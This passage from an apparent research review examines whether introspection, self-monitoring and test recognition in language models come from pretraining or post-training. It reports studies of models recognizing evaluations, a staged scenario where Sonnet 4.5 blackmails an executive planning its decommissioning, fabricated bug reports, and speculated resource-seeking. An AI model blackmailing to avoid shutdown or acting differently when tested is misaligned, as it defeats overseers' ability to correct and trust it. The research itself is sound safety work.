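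The directions the lens finds affect what the model does. On a question about how many legs an animal has, replacing "ant" with "spider" along these directions changed the answer from 6 to 8. The researchers also split each concept's vector into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens therefore seems to pick out the part of a signal that a readout can use. The base model also has and uses these representations, so post-training didn't create them all.

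### Reactions to the user's message

In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and says all the pain is gone. The researchers applied the lens at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything. With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, the tuned model's top words included "safely" and "maximum". With an overdose of 8,000 mg, they included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's top words included "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

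The researchers looked for the same pattern in 26 prompts. In nine, the user mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical. In ten, the user described a hazard without noticing it, and in seven, the user asked the model to choose something and not reveal it yet. For each prompt, the researchers listed words for the expected reaction, such as "sorry" and "grief", or used the model's eventual choice. These words ranked at or near the top in both models during the reply, but during the user's message they ranked high in the tuned model and typically not in the base model.

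The base model can thus form these reactions, and its replies were similar. After post-training, the reactions appear earlier. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a base model reading the user's message still has to predict the user's next word, while a tuned model can prepare its reply as it reads. Reacting earlier requires no new ability to recognize danger or grief. These reactions also concern the user's situation, not the model's own conduct.

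### Role-play and unwanted answers

The researchers ran three further experiments to look for signs that the model monitors itself. In the first, they used a system prompt to assign the model one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet. They also used 12 conversations, written by another model, in which the assistant drifted from its usual character. At the start of the assistant's turns, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked among the tuned model's top ten words. These words didn't when the system prompt identified the assistant as Claude, and they never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts.

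Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model tracking its departure from its normal character. But the lens finds words the model is disposed to say. If post-training taught the assistant to add disclaimers to role-play, "disclaimer" could rank highly without any self-checking.

In the second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 chose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. The researchers then prefilled its reply with the option it had rejected. Just after the words "Option A" or "Option B", "BUT" was much stronger in the tuned model than in the base model. In the tuned model, it was also much stronger after the rejected option than after the preferred option, a factual error, or an odd choice by someone else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing to raise food costs.

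The model almost never voiced this objection. In 88% of cases it argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its reply. When the prefill was a factual error or an odd choice like the campaigner's, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between noticing planted text and acting on it in their prefill experiments.

The base model's lack of a strong "BUT" is weak evidence that it can't check itself, because the preferences came from Sonnet 4.5 and the base model had no particular reason to object to either option. When it did have a reason, as with factual errors and odd choices by other people, conflict words such as "false" and "despite" appeared in both models. The ability to register conflict therefore seems to come from pretraining, and the assistant's preferences from post-training.

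### Failing to suppress a thought

The third experiment comes closest to self-monitoring, because nothing in the text shows whether the model has succeeded. The researchers told each model to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 40 concepts and also ran comparison trials in which they told the model to think about the concept. Both models copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept reached the lens's top five words in nearly every trial under either instruction. The table shows how often other words reached the top five at any point in the sentence.

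| Words in the top five | Base, told not to think | Tuned, told not to think | Either model, told to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fail" and related words | 17% | 93% | 0% |
| "Damn" | 30% | 82% | 0% |

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition. But a model that monitors its thoughts should produce "damn" after failing to suppress a concept and not after succeeding, and these trials contained almost no successes. The words could therefore be a response to the instruction itself, as the researchers acknowledge. A better test would tell the model that the concept is irrelevant to the task. This suppressed concepts more successfully in another of their experiments, so the trials would include both successes and failures.

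The base model's rates of 17% and 30% are well above zero, so post-training seems to have strengthened an association that already existed.

### How far to trust the lens

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) accepts that models store intermediate steps of their reasoning in something like a working memory, and that the lens can partly read it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, so he considers it better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. His team reproduced several of the paper's results in Qwen 3.6 27B, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. They didn't repeat the comparison of base and tuned models.

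The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, conclude that the base model already makes information widely available for reasoning but doesn't seem to monitor itself. That is a fair reading of the results, but the lens is much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. It can only identify concepts that correspond to single tokens, and, as *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out, it can't detect information that has no influence on the output. Post-training could therefore make an existing signal visible just by increasing its influence on the output.

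The choice of words may also favour the tuned model. Gurnee and colleagues looked for what else appeared when suppression failed, so they may have chosen "damn" because they had seen it in the tuned model. The same failure might appear as different words in a base model. A probe trained separately on each model to distinguish successful from failed suppression would avoid this problem. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and it treats post-training as a single step, so it can't show which stage matters.

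Gurnee and colleagues have evidence for how post-training could produce such changes. They propose that a model reasons silently using representations of things it might say, so training it to say different things also changes what it represents internally. To test this, they fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection when someone interrupted a task and asked for one.

They then tested it without any interruptions, on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but didn't affect the original model. Training a model to talk about its conduct can therefore change how it behaves even when it isn't talking about its conduct. But Haiku 4.5 had already been through post-training, so this shows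 only that the mechanism is possible.

### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It concerns the model's situation more than its internal states, but researchers have followed it through the stages of training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six tuned models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested real use or a test, for example by telling the model it was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt.

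They then used the probe to separate 100 real user messages from 100 prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. The probe's AUROC at its best layer was above 0.7 in all six models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness increases with model size.

Quoting the best layer's result overstates the probe's performance, because AUROC fell below chance at several layers, especially in the OLMo models. The user messages and MASK prompts also differ in topic, style and length. The matched pairs make it less likely that the probe relies on these differences, but they can't rule it out.

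Heidari and colleagues also tested four checkpoints each of OLMo 3 7B and 32B: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, and the final reasoning model. The base models already separated tests from ordinary messages. The separation improved significantly after SFT and then stayed about the same. From SFT onwards, the probe directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

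The representation thus comes at least partly from pretraining. Distinguishing test questions from casual messages helps a base model predict the text that follows, since the two tend to continue in different ways. But the base model may represent only the kind of text it is reading, and not that it is being tested itself.

How much SFT adds is harder to determine. The probe reads the last position of the prompt, and SFT teaches the model to use the chat format, so SFT may mainly change where the information is available. Other information also becomes easier to read at this stage. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that the accuracy of a probe for an unrelated property in OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. According to the paper, this doesn't show which stage formed the representation.

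### How often models mention the test

Heidari and colleagues measured how often models put this recognition into words by sampling three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 scored each reply as showing no awareness (0), weak or ambiguous signs (1), explicit awareness (2) or strategic adaptation to the test (3). Across the six models, only 0.17% to 6.10% of replies scored above 0. The table shows the results for the OLMo checkpoints.

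| Checkpoint | 7B, any sign | 7B, score of 2 or 3 | 32B, any sign | 32B, score of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.34% | 0.9% | 0.53% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 0.17% | 3.4% | 0.07% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 0.23% | 3.8% | 0.13% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 0.20% | 6.1% | 0.13% |

Only weak or ambiguous signs became more common after SFT. Clear signs were slightly more common in the base models, though they were very rare throughout. The final models also had more opportunity to mention a test because they wrote out their reasoning, while the base models replied directly.

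Reinforcement learning can increase these mentions further. In the 32B model, they rose from 3.8% after DPO to 6.1% in the final model, although the probe direction barely changed. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, make a cleaner comparison between OLMo 3 32B Think and OLMo 3.1 32B Think, which differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3.1's outputs mention being tested about twice as often. DPO's role is less clear, since a reader of Bharadwaj and Kirk's post pointed out that the DPO checkpoint's outputs mentioned tests less, which their explanation doesn't account for.

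The probe poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. Its score's correlation with the judge's was below 0.19 in every model. A low correlation was likely because few replies mentioned a test. If 5% of replies do so, even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only about 0.38. But random directions did about as well as the probe, so there is little evidence that the models' remarks depended on this representation.

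Steering gives some evidence of a causal link, though it may simply make the model talk about evaluation. Pushing activations towards the "evaluator" side raised the average judge score by up to about 0.2 points in OLMo 3 32B, 0.7 in OLMo 3 7B and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. The effect also appeared in the base models. Heidari and colleagues say in their abstract that it grows at every stage, but in the 32B model it was strongest in the base version.

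Gurnee and colleagues found stronger evidence that a tuned model uses its recognition of a test. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to decommission it. Removing lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" cut the share of replies in which the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 trials. Nanda objects that the intervention may only stop the model from writing those words, which would change its later reasoning.

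The lens may also be unreliable for detecting evaluation awareness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Anthropic's word-based measure had a median AUROC of 0.531, close to chance, across four benchmarks. A longer word list raised this to 0.717.

### What changes in each case

| Case | Base model | Main change after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions to the user | Appear during the reply | Link to the assistant's role: they appear earlier |
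| Role-play | "Fictional" and "disclaimer" don't rank highly | Probably the link to the role |
| Unwanted answers | Conflict words appear for errors | Link to the role: the assistant's preferences also trigger conflict |
| Failed suppression | Failure words appear in some trials | Stronger representation, not yet tied to actual failure |
| Recognizing a test | A probe separates tests from ordinary use | Clearer representation after SFT, more mentions after SFT and some reinforcement learning |

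The results for user reactions and unwanted answers support a mixed account, in which the base model can already assess danger and register conflict, and post-training ties these abilities to the assistant's point of view. This fits the idea that post-training selects the assistant from the characters a model learns in pretraining. The main evidence that post-training creates a new self-checking ability is the suppression experiment, but it doesn't yet show that the model detects its own failure.

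What a model says changes differently from its internal signals. The tuned model almost never voiced its "BUT", so post-training can strengthen an internal objection without making the model state it. The 32B model mentioned being evaluated more often after its internal representation of evaluation had stabilized.

A fairer test would give the base model a long prompt of dialogues that reveal the assistant's preferences, then prefill a choice that violates them. If "BUT" then appeared as strongly as in the tuned model, post-training would have supplied the character and its preferences, but not the ability to notice a violation.

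## What each answer implies for where alignment-relevant properties come from

A developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty needs to know which part of training to change. If the ability to self-monitor comes from pretraining, the developer can look for it in the base model and then try to get the tuned model to show it. If post-training builds the ability, the developer can learn little about it from the base model, and a change in the preference data could remove it by accident. An aligned model also needs to be disposed to report honestly what it detects, and that disposition may come from a different part of training.

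### If the ability comes from pretraining

Under the elicitation hypothesis, self-monitoring comes from pretraining data and scale, and post-training mainly determines how much of it users see. Developers would have good reason to audit base models, before post-training adds default answers such as "no, I notice nothing". A tuned model's failure on a test would be weak evidence that it lacks the ability. The strongest results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* came from the most capable Claude models, so scale may help, but the models also differed in post-training.

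The evidence that base models are worth auditing is stronger for character traits than for self-monitoring. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They had each checkpoint continue descriptions of a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite. They kept the coherent continuations that fitted the description and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's.

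This produced usable directions after only 0.22% of pretraining, although humour barely emerged by the end. Steering the fully tuned model with the early directions still brought out the traits, even though their cosine similarity to the final directions was only about 0.3. The results for Apertus 8B were similar, except that directions for evil extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the tuned model.

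An audit of the base model could therefore reveal how the model represents a trait, but not how strongly the tuned model will express it. In OLMo, steering towards evil or sycophancy became less effective only at the DPO stage. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) also reports that emotion probes work equally well on base and tuned models. Neither study tested whether a model can report on itself.

### The persona selection model

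Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

Part of their evidence comes from surprising effects of fine-tuning. For example, training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. They argue that the training makes the model more likely to simulate the sort of character who would sabotage code. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it no longer implies malice, and the broader misbehaviour doesn't appear.

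The persona selection model resembles the elicitation hypothesis, but it describes the assistant character, and self-monitoring is an ability of the network that produces the character. A novelist can write a convincing account of a character's thoughts without observing any thoughts. Marks and colleagues cite self-descriptions that suit a human character but are false of the model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and OpenAI's o3 claiming to have run code on its own laptop. If their account is right, a fluent self-report may come entirely from the character, and post-training might still have to create any ability to report on the model's activations accurately.

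In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters by having three tuned models play 275 roles and recording the average activations for each. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activations in its normal role minus its average across the other roles. Consultants and reviewers are near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards are far from it. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt other identities. When Qwen 3 32B played an economist, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

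The researchers then steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the tuned models' axes as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". With steering towards the Assistant, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly builds on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. The association with being an AI matters for self-monitoring because an accurate self-report has to describe an AI system rather than a helpful human.

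They also found nearly the same main dimensions of character in base Gemma. However, the input to base Gemma was role-play written by the tuned model, so some of the similarity may come from the text.

In long conversations, questions that pressed a model to reflect on its own processes tended to move it along the axis, away from the Assistant. Researchers who use such questions to test introspection may therefore be studying a persona that users rarely encounter.

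### Changing what a model reads about AI

If post-training selects a character from pretraining, changing the AI characters in pretraining text should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different text about AI. In two conditions, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

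| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The 6% figure is the most persuasive because the researchers had written no documents for those scenarios. The effect also persisted after SFT and DPO. When instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the tuned models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time if they had been trained on text about aligned AI and 34% if they had been trained on ordinary text.

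The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This complicates the idea that training on examples of misaligned AI makes an assistant misaligned. However, they trained only one model per condition and tested models by having them choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

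In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added the assistant's character to pretraining by inserting short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents. In a 3-billion-parameter model, doing this from the start of pretraining reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on less text, the reduction was only about 2 points.

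The benefit in these dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning examples expressed the same character. When the examples gave ordinary answers to the same prompts, the values had little effect on the assistant's choices. Minder and colleagues call the necessary link "persona binding". In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the written values. The model that had seen the article in pretraining still cited it at 21% of its usual rate, while the ordinary model never cited it. A disposition can thus come from pretraining and still need post-training to appear in the assistant's behavior.

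The two studies found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, compared with 13.2%). Minder and colleagues found that reflections added only at the end of pretraining didn't improve choices in the dilemmas but did help the model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Tice and colleagues' documents described choices much like those in the test, which may explain why adding them late was enough.

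*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, using documents about the model's intended behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents used in this stage, so the fine-tuning data alone doesn't determine a model's values.

These experiments measured values and did not test self-monitoring. Stories about an AI that admits mistakes might teach a model to sound modest, but it can't learn from them which of its own answers are wrong.

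### If post-training builds the ability

Under the acquisition hypothesis, the training stage and its data matter much more. Two tuned versions of one base model could differ in what they can detect about themselves, so developers would need to test each new version. The best example is the ability to detect injected concepts, which OLMo 3.1 gained from preference data that had nothing to do with introspection. A developer could therefore create or remove this ability without intending to.

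G. and Lindsey argue that post-training also changes how a model relates to the assistant character. In pretraining, a model predicts text it can't influence, but in use, the words it writes as the assistant become part of its later input. Developers also train the model only on the assistant's turns, often based on how well an answer works instead of how likely its text is. A model might therefore move from simulating the assistant to "enacting" it, and benefit from recognizing when it is the one writing.

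The lower entropy on a model's own text fits this reading. It also fits the persona selection model, because heavy training on one character would make that character's text more predictable. The effect appeared before any training on the model's own fresh output, so it is unlikely that the model first acquired it by learning from the consequences of its actions.

Marks and colleagues report a result that is harder to explain under a strict version of their account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a water supply. Asked to continue the user's message rather than answer as the assistant, the model gave "heads", the harmless outcome, a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The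 assistant's preferences, which came from post-training, had affected text outside the assistant's turn, but this doesn't show that the model knew it had those preferences.

Marks and colleagues expect the case for elicitation to weaken as developers do more post-training. A comment on the forum version of *The persona selection model* describes one way this could happen. Training on long tasks might teach a model to gather resources to help users, and the model might eventually pursue resources for their own sake. An audit of the base model would not find such a goal. This scenario is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about current models will hold for later ones.

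### What training rewards

*Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training produces honest self-reports. When training text contains a question about inner states, the model lowers its loss by predicting the answer in the text, which was written without access to this model's activations. The model can therefore learn to say what a person or an earlier assistant would say without using its own internal state.

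The post gives the example that models can't say exactly how many tokens a sentence contains, although they process every token. A reply points out that training gives models little reason to keep an exact count, so they may lack an internal count rather than habitually ignore one.

The general argument is stronger than the example, but it has limits. Ordinary text prediction can reward calibration even when nothing in the text asks about confidence. Atkinson and colleagues trained a model only on choices, and it learned to report its preferences fairly accurately. According to the post itself, reinforcement learning should sometimes reward introspection, because a model that notices it doesn't know an answer can avoid making one up.

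Researchers can also compute the right answer from the model's own record, as Xi and colleagues did for confidence and Park and colleagues did for whether the model knows an answer. The argument therefore applies best to questions about feelings and experience, where nobody can compute the right answer.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, studied answers of that kind in eight pairs of base and tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. He gave the tuned models prompts about themselves with and without the usual chat template. Another language model was used to check whether each reply contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or a claim of experience, such as "I feel".

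| Share of replies | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Claim of experience | 0.055 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Removing the template cut the tuned model's rate of disclaimers from 0.53 to 0.36 without changing its weights. In plain text, its rate was still 0.24 higher than the base model's, and that difference comes from changes post-training made to the weights.

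In three of the tuned models, Maczan found a direction that made disclaimers at least as common without the template as they were with it. The control was less convincing in Qwen, where a random vector of the same size lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 percentage points.

The study measures the models' default answers, not their accuracy. Without the template, the models may also treat the prompt as the start of a story. Gemma 2 9B, for example, wrote of "a ceaseless river of data" flowing through it. Still, a self-description that depends this much on formatting is poor evidence about the model's inner life. Auditors who want to know what a model will tell users should test it in the format those users get.

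### One signal, several self-reports

Many of the cases fit a mixed account, in which pretraining supplies a signal and later training decides how the answer uses it. A simple formula shows what this allows. Suppose a signal s is 1 when the model's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, and that

log-odds of saying "I may be wrong" = a · s + b.

Here a is the strength and direction of the readout, and b is the default answer. The table gives the chance of this warning for four invented models.

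| Model | a | b | Warning when wrong | Warning when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | −2 | 88% | 12% |
| Unconnected | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Reluctant | 4 | −8 | 2% | 0.03% |
| Reversed | −4 | 2 | 12% | 88% |

A probe for s would work equally well in all four models, so finding the signal in a base model doesn't show which of them post-training will produce. Training can connect such a signal to the answer, as in Laubrock's experiment with labelled authorship judgements.

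The readout can also depend on context, as it did when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved answers between the user's turn and the assistant's. A model could therefore report accurately in one setting and misleadingly in another. One worry is that it might report accurately only when it recognizes a test, since even base models carry some information about whether they are being tested. The studies of self-monitoring haven't shown a model doing this.

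In the mixed case, auditors can use a probe to help locate the cause of some failures. If the probe predicts that an answer is wrong but the model's output expresses certainty, the problem is probably in the readout or the default, and further training may fix it. This check requires a probe that works on new kinds of question, and it can't be used where the model has no signal to detect.

### From self-monitoring to alignment

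Better self-monitoring doesn't by itself make a model safer. G. and Lindsey point out that recognizing a prefilled answer could help a model resist jailbreaks, but might also make it behave unusually in safety tests that rely on prefills.

Two safety-related dispositions in one model can have different origins. When Minder and colleagues removed the direction that controls refusal, all their models became easy to jailbreak, but those that had read the reflections from the start of pretraining still made better choices in moral dilemmas than the others. The origin of one disposition would have been poor evidence about the origin of the other, and there is even less reason to assume that an ability and the disposition to use it well share an origin.

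Training a model to give a particular self-report may also affect its honesty elsewhere. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that could protect confidential instructions either by denying that it knows what they are or by saying that it can't disclose them. They argue that training the model to deny knowing them teaches it that the Assistant is a character who lies. They make a similar argument about training a model to say that it has no emotions, and suggest that the model could instead explain that it was trained to give a standard answer because the matter is uncertain.

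Developers could test this prediction by training one copy of a model to deny inner states and another to give the standard answer with its explanation, then comparing their honesty on unrelated questions. If the first copy lied more often, training it to deny inner states would have damaged its general honesty, which matters well beyond self-monitoring.
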